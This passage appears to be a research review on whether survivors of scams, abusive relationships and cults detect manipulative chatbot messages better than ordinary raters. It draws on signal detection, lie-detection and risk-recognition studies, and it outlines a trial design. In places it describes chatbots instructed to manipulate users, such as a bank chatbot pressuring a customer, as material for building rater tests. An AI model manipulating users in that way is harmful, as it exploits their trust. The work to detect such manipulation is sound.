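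The same team briefed Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without the reminder. Without any briefing, the model rated true claims 0.88 points higher than false ones on a seven-point scale, among claims about which it reported no factual knowledge. Describing the strategies without the reminder cut this difference to 0.44, because the model rated true claims as less believable. Adding the reminder raised the difference to 1.96. *Beyond Belief* (2026) also reports that most attempts to make language models more resistant to misinformation changed their response bias more than their discrimination. A developer that gives an LLM judge a list of manipulative cues should therefore check whether the list has only made the judge more suspicious.

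### Whom to compare

In a direct trial, several groups would rate the same messages and conversations. Survivors of scams, coercive relationships and cults should form separate groups because their experiences differ so much. The table lists the people and systems to compare them with.

| Comparison group | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary raters, matched on age, education and experience with chatbots | Do survivors do better than the people developers now hire? |
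| Ordinary raters who have had a few hours of training | Could training replace the experience? |
| Professionals without the experience, such as counsellors and fraud investigators | Is knowing about manipulation from work enough? |
| An LLM judge | Do survivors notice anything that a much cheaper method misses? |

For a developer, the most important comparison is between survivors and trained raters. If a few hours of training bring ordinary raters up to the survivors' level, training them will usually be easier than recruiting survivors. To make the comparison fair, researchers should train raters on both harmless and manipulative examples and tell them after each answer whether they were right.

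The LLM judge should score every item on a scale, so researchers can draw a ROC curve for it too. They should also check which items it gets wrong. Survivors could have a lower AUC than the judge and still be worth hiring if they reliably caught a kind of manipulation it missed.

The trial could also test the threshold explanation directly. After the first half, researchers would ask everyone to flag anything that might be manipulative. If ordinary raters then match the survivors' hit rate from the first half, with no more false alarms than the survivors had in that half, the survivors' advantage came only from a lower threshold.

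### What the raters would read

Half of the test conversations should be manipulative and half harmless. To get reliable labels, researchers could instruct a model to manipulate in some conversations and help honestly in others, then keep only the conversations where experts' classifications match the instructions.

The harmless items should resemble the manipulative ones in topic, length and emotional tone. They should include sincere sympathy, a real deadline and a blunt but honest argument. If all the warm messages in the test are manipulative, a rater who distrusts warmth will get a high d' without any skill that would carry over to ordinary conversations.

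Even with well-matched items, a single average threshold can hide differences. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, distinguish people's general readiness to call information true from their tendency to accept information that fits their views. Similarly, survivors may be much more suspicious of messages that resemble what happened to them but no more suspicious of other messages. Someone who left a jealous partner may flag any chatbot that asks where the user has been. Researchers should therefore compare false alarms on familiar and unfamiliar themes.

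A balanced test measures ability efficiently, but raters may set a different threshold for flagging when only a few messages in a hundred are manipulative. The trial should include a second, more realistic set in which manipulation is rare, so researchers can estimate what share of flags would be correct in practice.

Raters should judge both single messages and long conversations. Some of the long conversations should build pressure so slowly that it isn't evident in any single message, and others should be harmless but equally long. Before they see the data, researchers should write down which kind of item they expect each group of survivors to judge best. They could also show some raters only single messages from the long conversations. If survivors have an advantage only when they see the whole conversation, they are probably detecting the pattern across messages.

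In long conversations, it would be useful to have raters judge each message, to show when they first became suspicious. But someone who judges 30 messages has 30 chances to raise a false alarm. Each rater should also give one overall rating at the end, and researchers should compare early warnings in manipulative conversations with those in harmless ones.

### How many people and how many messages

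The required number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Researchers usually express it as a standardised difference, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (standardised difference)²

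The trial would need about 175 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3, or about 63 per group to detect a difference of 0.5. With three groups of survivors and three human comparison groups, the total would be about 1,050 people for a difference of 0.3 and 378 for 0.5. If researchers want to test each kind of survivor against ordinary raters and correct for making three comparisons, they would need about 233 people per group, instead of 175, to detect a difference of 0.3.

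Former cult members may be hard to find in such numbers. A larger comparison group can make up for some of the shortage. To detect a difference of 0.3 without the correction, a trial with 100 former members would need about 700 ordinary raters. With fewer than 88 former members, no number of ordinary raters would be enough.

These figures apply only to the sample of messages in the trial, but researchers want to know how survivors would do on new ones. Survivors might be far better at noticing false sympathy and no better at noticing false urgency, so their measured advantage would depend on which messages were in the test, however many people took part.

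Suppose survivors' average advantage is 0.3, but the advantage varies from message to message with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale. The variance of the measured difference is then roughly 2/n + 0.5²/k, where n is the number of people per group and k is the number of different messages. For the same 80% chance of detecting the advantage, the trial would need:

| Different messages in the trial | People per group |
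|---|---|
| 20 | No number is enough |
| 40 | About 384 |
| 100 | About 224 |
| 200 | About 196 |

Nobody knows how much survivors' advantage would vary, so a pilot study should estimate that variation. The table still shows why a large pool of messages is worth the effort. Each person can rate a random subset of the pool, as long as every group covers the same messages. The final analysis should treat both the people and the messages as samples from larger populations.

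Each person also needs to rate many messages. If a rater's true d' is 1.10, an estimate based on 20 manipulative and 20 harmless messages has a standard error of about 0.43. That is nearly three-quarters of the 0.59 gap between the better survivors and the ordinary raters in the example. The Indian headline studies used only two true and six fake headlines in each test, which Seabrooke and colleagues call a major limitation.

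### Volunteers, age, education and distress

Survivors who volunteer for a study of manipulation may be unusual. They may have read a lot about the subject or spent years in a support group, while many ordinary raters sign up for the money. Advertising for survivors could also influence the results, because people who know they were chosen for their experience may feel they ought to find manipulation.

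Researchers would do better to recruit from a large general panel, warn everyone that some conversations contain manipulation, and ask about past experiences of manipulation only after participants have rated the conversations. This would probably work for scam victims, but researchers may have to find former cult members through support organisations. They could then ask each former member to bring a sibling or friend of similar age who was never in the cult. That person would be a better match than a stranger, but may have learned about manipulation from the former member.

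Age and education could produce a difference between the groups even if past manipulation had no effect. If the scam victims in the trial are older than the ordinary raters, they may have used chatbots less and find normal chatbot behaviour odd. Matching the groups on age and education removes most of this problem. But a cult or a controlling partner may have kept a survivor out of school or university, and adjusting for education may then also remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

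Current distress is harder to deal with. It may lower d' by making it difficult to concentrate, or lower the threshold by making everything look threatening, and it may also be a result of the manipulation. A developer deciding whom to hire needs the comparison without adjusting for distress, since it would be hiring survivors as they are. To find out whether survivors learned anything from the experience, researchers could measure distress, compare more and less distressed survivors, and include ordinary raters who are distressed for other reasons, such as a bereavement. If health screening has kept the most distressed survivors out of the trial, the results will apply only to survivors who would pass the screening.

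Matching survivors with other people cannot show that the experience caused a difference, because the two groups may have differed beforehand. For scams, researchers could test a large panel, wait a year or two, and test everyone again with different messages. They could then compare the change in d' and c among people who were scammed in the meantime with the change among everyone else. To avoid mistaking easier messages for better detection, they should give half of the panel the two sets of messages in the opposite order.

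## Whether experience makes people better lie detectors

There is no direct trial, so the largest body of related evidence is research on lie detection. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people who meet many liars, such as police officers and prisoners, are better than students at telling lies from truths. Police officers generally do no better than students. Prisoners may do better, but they are also more suspicious.

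### How well people detect lies

In a typical experiment, some people record short statements, true and false, and others judge which are lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies with 24,483 judges. The statements came from strangers and had a median length of 52 seconds, and the judges could not check them. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to believe people, so they recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

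The average d' was 0.24, far below the 1.10 assumed for ordinary raters in the worked example above. The response bias works out at about 0.17, a mild reluctance to call a statement a lie. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also mistook more truths for lies (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths correlated at −0.53). The studies therefore differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

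The results are poor partly because lying produces few outward signs. DePaulo and colleagues (2003) examined 158 possible signs and found that most had no connection with lying and the rest had only a weak one. Liars gave slightly fewer details, for example, and spoke in a slightly higher voice. People also have mistaken ideas about what to look for. Levine (2018) points out that people all over the world believe liars avoid eye contact.

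Experience could correct mistaken ideas about how liars behave, but it couldn't make up for a lack of real signs. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail*, compared mistaken ideas with weak signs as explanations for poor lie detection and concluded that weak signs are the main limit. People's judgements follow the real signs more closely than their stated beliefs would suggest. If this is right, even a very experienced judge of short statements has only weak signs to go on.

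People also differ very little in how well they detect lies. In a second meta-analysis, Bond and DePaulo (2008) found that, after correcting for luck, people's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. People differed much more in how readily they believed others. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, found no individual differences in accuracy, whether the judges heard their native language or a foreign one.

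Some people may be consistently better than others at detecting certain kinds of lie. *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) tested students twice, a week apart. Their scores were consistent when they watched children answer yes-or-no questions about a misdeed, but not when they watched adults give longer accounts. A developer that chose survivors for their high scores on a single test using longer adult accounts would mostly be choosing people who had been lucky.

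Psychologists ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), however, argue that people detect lies better when missing one would be dangerous, but that they may do so unconsciously because accusing someone of lying is socially risky. This claim is controversial and hard to reconcile with a 47% detection rate for lies. If it is true, it could help survivors as raters, because labeling a chatbot's messages doesn't involve accusing anyone and so carries little social risk. But survivors who detected lies unconsciously would have trouble explaining their judgments to other raters.

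### Police officers, prisoners and "wizards"

Bond and DePaulo defined experts as people whose jobs expose them to lies, including police and customs officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. In 20 comparisons, experts and other people judged the same statements. The experts did worse by 0.025 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no difference. Bond and DePaulo also compared experts in some studies with non-experts in others. Here the experts seemed about one percentage point more accurate, but this advantage disappeared after adjusting for other differences between the studies. The experts in this second comparison were also more sceptical, calling 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for non-experts.

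Gongola, Scurich and Quas (2017), summarised in Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, combined 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged whether 1,858 children were lying. The adults were right 54% of the time, recognising 64% of the truths and 47.5% of the lies. Professionals such as teachers, social workers and police officers slightly outperformed laypeople. But only 12 of the experiments included professionals, and comparing groups across different experiments can mislead in the same way as it can with Bond and DePaulo's studies.

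Some selected groups have done much better. Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank (1999), in *A Few Can Catch a Liar*, reported high accuracy in two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists, who watched videotapes of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions. All three groups had a special interest or skill in deception. Their work may have made them good at spotting lies, or they may have taken an interest because they were already good at it. If survivors who volunteered to test chatbots did well, it would be similarly unclear whether their experience was the reason.

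O'Sullivan and Ekman (2004) then searched for exceptional lie detectors, whom they called wizards. A wizard had to score at least 80% on at least two of three lie-detection tests on which most people score close to 50%. They eventually found about 50.

Bond and Uysal (2007) objected that anyone who tests enough people will find some who score this well by luck. On a test of ten statements, someone who guesses has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right, and a 0.86% chance of doing so on at least two out of three such tests. Among 10,000 guessers, about 86 would qualify as wizards.

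O'Sullivan (2007) replied that the critics had misdescribed how she and Ekman selected people, and had used a theoretical distribution of scores instead of the observed one. She and her colleagues have also tested thousands of college students without finding a wizard. This is a good argument against luck as the explanation, provided the students took enough of the tests to qualify, because luck should produce wizards among students as often as among anyone else.

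The obvious way to settle the matter is to test the high scorers again. Two correctional officers have passed such a check. They judged videotaped statements by people on parole and scored over 80% in the first assessment and 90% in the second, with no sign of bias towards calling statements true or false. So a few real experts may exist, but they are too rare for us to learn much from them about the average survivor, and most people who do the same jobs have not become experts at detecting lies.

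Prisoners are a closer match for survivors than police officers are, since they have to live among people who may deceive them. *Suspicious minds* (Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 52 prison inmates and 52 students judged videotaped witness statements. The inmates caught more of the lies but were no better at recognising the truths, and they had a pronounced tendency to call statements lies. Suspicion can't fully explain their results, because their overall accuracy was better than chance, and someone who calls everything a lie is right only half the time if half the statements are lies. The students' accuracy was not better than chance, but that alone doesn't establish that the inmates were more accurate overall than the students. The experiment gives some support to the idea that experience can teach people something about detecting lies, but it also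 shows the heightened suspicion one might fear in survivors.

The inmates may have had better information. In *Imprisoned knowledge*, Granhag, Andersson and Strömwall found that prisoners held less stereotyped beliefs about how liars behave than students or prison staff did. The staff work in the same buildings as the prisoners, so being around liars does not seem to be enough to correct these stereotypes.

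Deceiving people and detecting deception may also be separate skills. *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that tested prisoners and members of the public on both skills. Better liars were also better lie detectors among the public, but not among prisoners. A developer should therefore not assume that the survivors who are best at provoking manipulation will also be the best at rating it.

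Survivors may have noticed the manipulation that once worked on them, because people can notice a lie and say nothing. The 42 maximum-security inmates in *Deception behind bars* generally thought that people can detect lies but may tolerate them to avoid conflict. This is only the opinion of a small group of prisoners, but it fits coercive relationships well, since people who fear their partners have good reason not to challenge them.

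### Why experience often fails to teach

Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the situation contains cues that regularly accompany particular outcomes and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers do not, because prices are too unpredictable for even long practice to help much.

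Police and customs officers have only weak signs of lying to go on, and their feedback is patchy. A customs officer who searches a suitcase finds out at once whether the suspicion was justified, but one who waves a smuggler through may never learn of the mistake. Prisoners probably get better feedback. Hartwig and colleagues suggest that this may explain the inmates' results, though they did not measure how much feedback anyone had received.

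Without good feedback, people can also come to rely on the wrong signs. *Deception Detection* (Vrij, 2015) discusses a method of questioning suspects that treats shifting posture and averted eyes as signs of guilt. The firm that developed it says it has trained more than 300,000 professionals in interviewing and interrogation. In one experiment, observers who had learned the method's visual signs were worse at detecting lies than untrained observers. In another study, police officers judged clips of real murder, rape and arson suspects, and those who relied more on such signs were less accurate.

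How a survivor fares on the two conditions depends on what happened to her. A woman who spent eight years with a coercive partner had far more practice with his behaviour than any judge in a laboratory, and that behaviour may have been quite regular, but all of her practice was with one man. Familiarity with a speaker helps a little. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, judges who had already seen the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. But some of what she learned about her partner applies only to him. If she learned that he always went quiet before he lost his temper, for example, that will not help her judge a chatbot.

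A survivor of a coercive relationship may eventually be certain that it was coercive without knowing which of the thousands of things her partner said and did were part of the coercion. A generous birthday present, for example, could have been meant to keep her from leaving or simply to please her. In experiments, people who hear only whether each judgement was right or wrong improve very little. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) suggests this is because they aren't told which signs they should have used. A survivor who has gone through old messages with a counsellor may therefore have learned much more about which signs matter than one who knows only that the relationship was coercive.

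Someone who has known one coercive partner, and few others well, probably lacks harmless comparisons more than anything else. Suppose 90% of coercive partners often ask where their partner is, but so do 60% of other partners. The question is then only a weak sign of coercion. She has seen how reliably it went with coercion but can't tell how common it is elsewhere, so she will tend to treat it as a strong sign. The same would be true of a chatbot's compliments or its questions about the user's friends. People who have also had several ordinary relationships should be less prone to this mistake, so researchers who test survivors should ask about those relationships too.

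### What training achieves

Training can teach people some of what experience does not. Hauch and colleagues combined 30 studies, with 3,614 participants in total, that compared trained and untrained judges. Training improved accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, but the effect depended on what people were taught.

| What the training covered | Studies | Improvement in accuracy (standard deviations) |
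|---|---|---|
| Feedback on whether each judgement was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Body language, tone of voice or both | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of methods | 9 | 0.34 |
| The content of what people say | 7 | 0.65 |

Removing one unusually successful study cuts the effect of feedback to 0.06, indistinguishable from zero. Training in verbal content worked best, probably because what people say is a better clue to lying than how they behave. Trainees learned, for instance, that true accounts tend to be more detailed and more logically structured, and that truthful people more often correct themselves or admit forgetting something.

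Courses of up to 20 minutes had almost no effect (−0.03), compared with 0.39 for those of 21 to 60 minutes and 0.49 for longer ones, though only three studies tested courses of more than an hour. Published studies reported larger gains (0.37) than unpublished ones (0.20), so the true average may be somewhat below 0.33.

Training may work partly by changing how suspicious people are. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, training improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and the recognition of truths by only 0.06. Courses that taught signs of truth improved the recognition of truths by 0.78, while courses that taught signs of lying did not improve it. Most studies published too little data for Hauch and colleagues to separate ability from response bias. In one experiment they cite, trainees taught useless signs of lying called more statements lies, and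 those taught equally useless signs of truth called more statements true.

These results suggest that survivors would need a fairly large advantage over untrained raters to beat trained ones. If survivors outperformed untrained raters by 0.33 standard deviations, an hour's course might give those raters the same improvement, and a good course in verbal content might give them twice as much. The results also suggest training survivors. This training could focus on harmless conversations and signs of honest advice, which their experience is least likely to have taught them to recognize.

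The specific verbal signs probably won't carry over to chatbots, because they are based on the idea that people describe remembered events differently from invented ones. A language model has no memory of having lived through anything, and it can easily add convincing detail to a false story. The more general advice to pay attention to what someone says and ignore how sincere they seem should still apply.

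### From spoken lies to manipulative text

Raters of chatbot messages can't see a face or hear a voice, but this is probably a smaller handicap than it seems, and a face may even distract people from the words. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people who read a transcript detected lies about as accurately as people who heard a recording or watched a video with sound, and more accurately than people who watched a silent video. People were also more suspicious of transcripts than of videos with sound.

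A more serious difference is that lie-detection experiments test whether people can tell if a statement is false, but manipulative statements can be true, like the bank chatbot's remarks about the customer's mother. Someone could be bad at detecting lies and still be good at noticing this kind of manipulation. The experiments also use brief statements from strangers, which are too short for a pattern to emerge.

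Manipulation in text may leave clearer traces than lying does. If the prompts in the ChatbotManip dataset are taken as ground truth, its raters distinguished conversations in which the model was told to use a named tactic from helpful ones with a d' of about 2.3, almost ten times the average for lies. The distinction was easy to make, since a model told to guilt-trip someone may do it crudely. But the result suggests that people detect obvious manipulation better than their poor record with lies would imply, and that there may be cues regular enough to learn. It also means that ordinary raters have little room to improve on obvious cases. If survivors have an advantage, it is more likely to be in conversations where nobody told the model to use a tactic, or where the tactic is subtle.

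Unlike a rater of finished transcripts, a red-teamer can ask questions. Vrij describes a shift in research from watching suspects for nervousness to questioning them in ways that make lies easier to see, such as asking unexpected questions or presenting evidence that the interviewer has held back. Some of these methods depend on lying being mentally tiring, which is unlikely to matter for a language model, but others could be adapted. For example, a tester could mention that her sister advises against the bank's fund and see whether the chatbot answers the sister's argument or casts doubt on the sister.

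In the studies that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people who talked to the speaker were no more accurate than onlookers and were more inclined to believe what they heard. It would therefore make sense to also have someone who took no part in the conversation rate the transcript.

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch lies by studying the liar. When researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie, they usually described evidence or information from others that turned up days, weeks or months later. Many survivors must have found out this way, from a bank statement or a conversation with a partner's former wife. They may have gained a habit of checking more than a talent for spotting manipulation, and a rater with a single transcript has nothing to check it against. A developer that wants to use this habit should let raters look up a chatbot's claims, read its earlier conversations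 with the same user and see how it answers a user who wants the opposite.

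## How abuse and coercive relationships affect the recognition of danger

A conversation can become dangerous even if nobody lies. Psychologists use the term "risk recognition" for how early a person notices the danger. They have studied it mainly in women who have been sexually assaulted, hoping to explain revictimisation, which means being victimised again by a different perpetrator.

Revictimisation is common. *Risk Recognition, Attachment Anxiety, Self-Efficacy, and State Dissociation Predict Revictimization* (Bockers, Roepke and colleagues, 2014) puts the risk for victims of childhood sexual abuse at two to three times that of other people. *Factors Associated with Revictimization in Intimate Partner Violence* (2024) combined four studies and found that childhood sexual abuse raised the odds of repeated partner violence by a factor of 2.65. The perpetrators are to blame. But researchers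 have also found signs that abuse can dull people's sense of danger, which may make survivors poor raters, and signs that it can sharpen that sense, which may make them good ones.

### Pressing a key as a date escalates

Several experiments use an audiotape that Marx and Gross developed in 1995. In it, a man ignores his date's refusals and then sexually assaults her. Listeners signal when they think something is wrong, and researchers treat an early signal as good risk recognition.

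In the German version by Bockers and colleagues, actors play Felix and Lisa, who have dated once before. After about a minute and a half, Felix compliments Lisa's dress and invites her outside. Just before the four-minute mark, he asks for a kiss, and she objects to where he is touching her. Later he suggests that they stop seeing each other, which leads her to soothe him, and after five and a half minutes he threatens to hurt her. The researchers asked listeners to imagine being Lisa and to press a key as soon as they felt uncomfortable. Listeners could hear the rest of the tape after pressing the key, so they didn't have to delay out of curiosity.

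The 85 listeners were women aged 21 to 64. Women in the revictimised group had suffered traumatic sexual or physical violence in at least two periods of life, from different perpetrators. Women in a second group had suffered it only in childhood or only in adolescence, though sometimes more than once. The third group had no history of trauma.

| | Victimised in one period | Revictimised | Never victimised |
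|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22 | 34 | 29 |
| Average time before pressing the key | 132 seconds | 197 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Standard deviation | 91 seconds | 117 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Attachment anxiety | 3.9 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Self-efficacy | 21.0 | 20.4 | 31.6 |
| Dissociation just after the tape | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Attachment anxiety is a fear of abandonment and a need for reassurance in close relationships. Self-efficacy is confidence in one's ability to cope, and dissociation is a feeling of detachment from one's body and emotions.

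The women with no history of trauma pressed the key, on average, around the time Felix asks for a kiss. Those victimised in one period pressed it more than a minute and a half earlier. The revictimised women pressed it later than those victimised in one period, but still earlier than the women with no history of trauma.

Bockers and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic changed the odds of belonging to one group rather than another, with the other characteristics held constant. The characteristics were reaction time, attachment anxiety, self-efficacy, dissociation, assertiveness, sensation seeking, and proneness to guilt and to shame. Only reaction time and attachment anxiety distinguished the two abused groups. Each extra second before the key press lowered the odds that a woman belonged to the one-period group by about 1%, and each extra point of attachment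 anxiety roughly halved them. Dissociation and self-efficacy, but not reaction time, distinguished revictimised women from those with no history of trauma.

The full model classified 80% of the women correctly: 28 of the 34 revictimised women, 13 of the 22 victimised in one period and 27 of the 29 never victimised. It would probably do worse with new women, because the researchers tested it on the same data they had used to build it.

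Bockers and colleagues interpret the results as heightened recognition in the one-period group, not impairment in the revictimised group. But both abused groups were psychiatric inpatients, while the women without trauma were students and people who answered online announcements. So mental illness or its treatment could explain the large gap between the one-period group and the women without trauma. Comparing the two inpatient groups is fairer because they had similar rates of depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and borderline personality disorder.

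Even there, the groups overlap a great deal. If reaction times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman from the one-period group would press the key sooner than a randomly chosen revictimised woman only about two times in three. A developer would learn more from testing each applicant than from asking how often she has experienced abuse.

### Noticing late and leaving late

*Women's risk perception and sexual victimization* (Gidycz, McNamara and Edwards, 2006) reviews earlier experiments, which agree only partly with the German one. Wilson, Calhoun and Bernat (1999) played the tape to 330 university students and asked them to stop it when the man had "gone too far". Women who had been assaulted several times took longer than women who had been assaulted once or never. Bockers and colleagues also found that revictimised women reacted later than women with a more limited history of abuse,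 but they found no delay relative to women with no such history.

Other results are harder to fit into a pattern. Soler-Baillo, Marx and Sloan (2005) found that victims as a whole reacted later than non-victims. Yeater and O'Donohue (2002) found that women with a single assault took longest to train to recognise risk in a written story. *Risk Recognition and Sensation Seeking in Revictimization and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Volkert, Randjbar and colleagues, 2013) used five audio scenarios and found no general difference between revictimised, once-victimised and non-traumatised people. In a sample of 94 women from the general community, revictimised women did not react later than others.

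Reviewers disagree about what one of the best-designed experiments found. Messman-Moore and Brown (2006) gave 262 female university students two written scenarios, one with a stranger and one with an acquaintance, and asked when they would feel uncomfortable and when they would leave. They contacted the women again eight months later. Bockers and colleagues report that women victimised only in childhood noticed the threat significantly earlier than the rest, but Gidycz and colleagues, who read the paper before it was published, report that a history of victimisation made no difference to women's recognition of the threat.

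The follow-up results are clearer. Women who said they would leave late were more likely to be assaulted in the next eight months, but women who became uncomfortable late were not. Noticing danger and getting away from it seem to be separate problems. Fereidooni, Daniels and Lommen (2023) make the same distinction in *Childhood Maltreatment and Revictimization*, a systematic review of 71 studies, only two of which deal with detecting risk. They warn that someone who stays longer may have noticed the danger but stayed for other reasons, such as wanting relief from painful feelings.

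Two experiments reviewed by Gidycz and colleagues support this. In a community sample of 318 women, VanZile-Tamsen, Testa and Livingston (2005) found that women with and without a history of victimisation were equally uncomfortable with a man's advances. But women victimised in both childhood and later life expected that they would resist less directly. Naugle (2000) showed 80 students three videos that did not depict an assault. Women who had been victimised rated all three situations as riskier than the other women did, but were more willing to go along with what the man wanted.

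Staying in a situation after noticing danger would not affect how well someone rates a chatbot's messages, because a rater only has to notice the danger. This removes one objection to hiring people who have been abused repeatedly. The finding that they may also notice danger later than other survivors remains a concern, but it is too inconsistent to justify excluding them. The experiments do show that "has been abused" is a poor criterion for choosing raters, since it combines the fastest group in the German experiment with a much slower one.

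### Early warnings and false alarms

The audiotape has a serious flaw as a test of detection. The date always ends in assault, so a listener who presses the key in the first second gets the best possible score. A second version, in which Felix accepts Lisa's first refusal and they go on talking, would show how many early key presses are false alarms.

Breitenbecher (1999) showed 224 female students a video of an acquaintance rape and another of a romantic evening with only one sign of risk and no assault. The women identified only about a quarter of the risk factors, and past victimisation was unrelated to how well they did. However, Gidycz and colleagues note that the study defined victimisation very broadly, which may have hidden a difference between women who had been victimised and those who had not.

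There are good reasons to expect survivors to be more suspicious than other people. *Taking Off the Rose-Colored Glasses* (2025) points out that sexual assault survivors tend to see themselves as more at risk than other people do and to feel less safe. This view is often realistic, because revictimisation is common, but it could produce false alarms if survivors applied it to a chatbot that was only being friendly.

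In a study of 2,752 American twins, Chen and colleagues (2012) found that people who reported more childhood maltreatment were somewhat more likely to read hostile intentions into other people's behaviour (a correlation of 0.18). This may be the most relevant result for raters, because their task is largely to judge the intention behind a remark. But the correlation leaves most of the variation between people unexplained, so many survivors will be no more suspicious than average.

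Part of the explanation may be hyperarousal, the group of PTSD symptoms that includes being constantly on guard and easily startled. Among the revictimised women in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, those who stopped the tape earlier had more of these symptoms. Hyperarousal may help people notice danger, or it may just lower their threshold for calling something dangerous.

Fereidooni and colleagues describe two studies in which hyperarousal helped account for the link between sexual victimisation in childhood and in adulthood. They suggest that hyperarousal may interfere with detecting risk rather than improve it. People who also feel alarmed in safe situations get little guidance from that feeling about which situations to leave. But both studies measured everything at one point in time, so the hyperarousal may have resulted from the later assault.

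A developer that screens out recruits with trauma symptoms might exclude the people who react earliest to danger, but nobody has shown whether they are also the most accurate.

### Betrayal, trust and broken rules

According to the psychologist Jennifer Freyd's betrayal trauma theory, a child who depends on an abusive parent blocks out the betrayal, because confronting or avoiding the parent would endanger the relationship that keeps the child alive. Freyd proposed that this helps at the time but, as a lasting habit, could make the adult worse at recognising betrayal and judging whom to trust. Much the same could happen to an adult who depends on a coercive partner for money or a home.

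DePrince (2005) tested this idea with a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. For example, the rule might be "If you borrow the car, you must fill the tank". Each of four cards describes a different person. One side shows whether the person borrowed the car, and the other shows whether they filled the tank. The visible sides read "borrowed the car", "did not borrow the car", "filled the tank" and "did not fill the tank". You need to turn over the first and last cards to find anyone who broke the rule.

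Some of DePrince's puzzles used rules of social exchange like this one, and others used rules that keep people safe. Fereidooni and colleagues report that revictimised people made more errors on both kinds than people victimised only in childhood. People with severe dissociation also made more errors. Some psychologists think the mind has a specialised mechanism for catching cheats. If so, abuse may have damaged it, but López Astorga replies that critics have challenged this theory. The errors could have another cause, such as poor concentration. Whatever their cause, they would matter to a developer, because a rater who follows written guidelines also has to check behaviour against a rule. However, applying a rule such as "a chatbot must not make users feel guilty for leaving" takes much more judgement than applying a rule about petrol.

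In *The Impact of Betrayal Trauma on the Tendency to Trust*, Gobin and Freyd (2014) used a game with real money to look for the effects of betrayal. They gave 216 students $10 each and let them send any part of it to an anonymous online partner. They told the students that the amount would triple on arrival and that the partner could then return some of it. The partner was in fact a computer program that always returned $1.

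Students who had been seriously harmed by someone very close to them said they trusted people less than students with no trauma did, but they sent a stranger almost as much money ($5.47, against $5.78). The researchers had expected their trust to be either extremely high or extremely low, and it was neither. People's descriptions of their own trust may therefore be a poor guide to how they behave, at least with a stranger and a few dollars at stake.

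Afterwards, 7% of the students with a history of close betrayal said they had believed their partner was human, compared with 21% of the others. No student had a human partner, so anyone who doubted every online partner would have been right, and the difference does not show that the students with a history of betrayal were better at detecting a machine. The low level of belief also weakens the main result, because people who think they are playing against a computer have no one to trust or distrust.

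Studies of how well people read others' emotions and intentions also suggest a small disadvantage. *Early Life Adversity and Social Cognition in the General Adult Population* (Mackey, Dunne and Ahern, 2025) combined studies of adults without psychiatric diagnoses. Those who reported more childhood adversity were slightly worse at recognising emotions (average correlation about −0.12) and somewhat worse at inferring what others think, feel or intend (about −0.24). Each average comes from only three studies. Even the stronger correlation would explain only about 6% of the differences between people, so it is of little use for judging any one applicant. Almost all the studies relied on adults' memories of childhood, and few covered people whose first experience of abuse was with an adult partner.

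### Angry faces and hidden talents

The best-known evidence that abuse can sharpen perception comes from Seth Pollak's research on children. Pollak and Sinha (2002) showed children pictures of faces that gradually became clearer. Physically abused children correctly recognised anger from less visual information than other children did. This skill is useful to a child with a violent parent, since a second's warning may be enough to get out of the way.

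In an earlier experiment by Pollak, Cicchetti and colleagues (2000), preschool children matched a face to an emotional situation. Physically abused children were biased towards choosing the angry face, while neglected children had more trouble telling emotions apart. Physically abused children may therefore be both quicker to see real anger and readier to see anger that isn't there. The difference between abuse and neglect is another reason not to assume that everyone with a painful childhood learned the same things from it.

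It is also unclear whether the skill lasts. English and colleagues (2018) tested 126 female university students with the images Pollak's team used in its later work. Mackey and colleagues include this study in their review. Childhood maltreatment was unrelated to how much information the students needed to recognise anger, fear or emotions in general. The students may have suffered milder abuse than the children in Pollak's studies, or they may have lost the skill as their surroundings became safer.

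Some adults remain unusually attentive to threat. *Gender Differences in Threat Biases* (Cowden Hindash, 2019) reports that women with PTSD paid much more attention to threatening faces than women without PTSD or men did. The effect was 1.19 standard deviations and was related to trauma from interpersonal violence, especially sexual assault. But people who look longer at threatening faces don't necessarily judge threats more accurately.

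Bugental, Shennum and colleagues (2001) studied lie detection and reported that children with a history of abuse were better at it than other children. This is the most direct support for the proposal from research on abuse, but it is a single early finding, and the children could watch the speakers as they lied.

Willem Frankenhuis, Bruce Ellis and their colleagues have built a wider research programme, known as hidden talents, around such findings. They argue that psychologists have concentrated on what hardship damages and overlooked abilities that it may preserve or improve. Someone who grows up among violent or unpredictable people has reason to become good at tracking who dominates whom or noticing a change of mood. Ordinary tests, which use abstract material in a calm room, could miss these abilities. The theory predicts narrow gains on problems like those the person had to solve.

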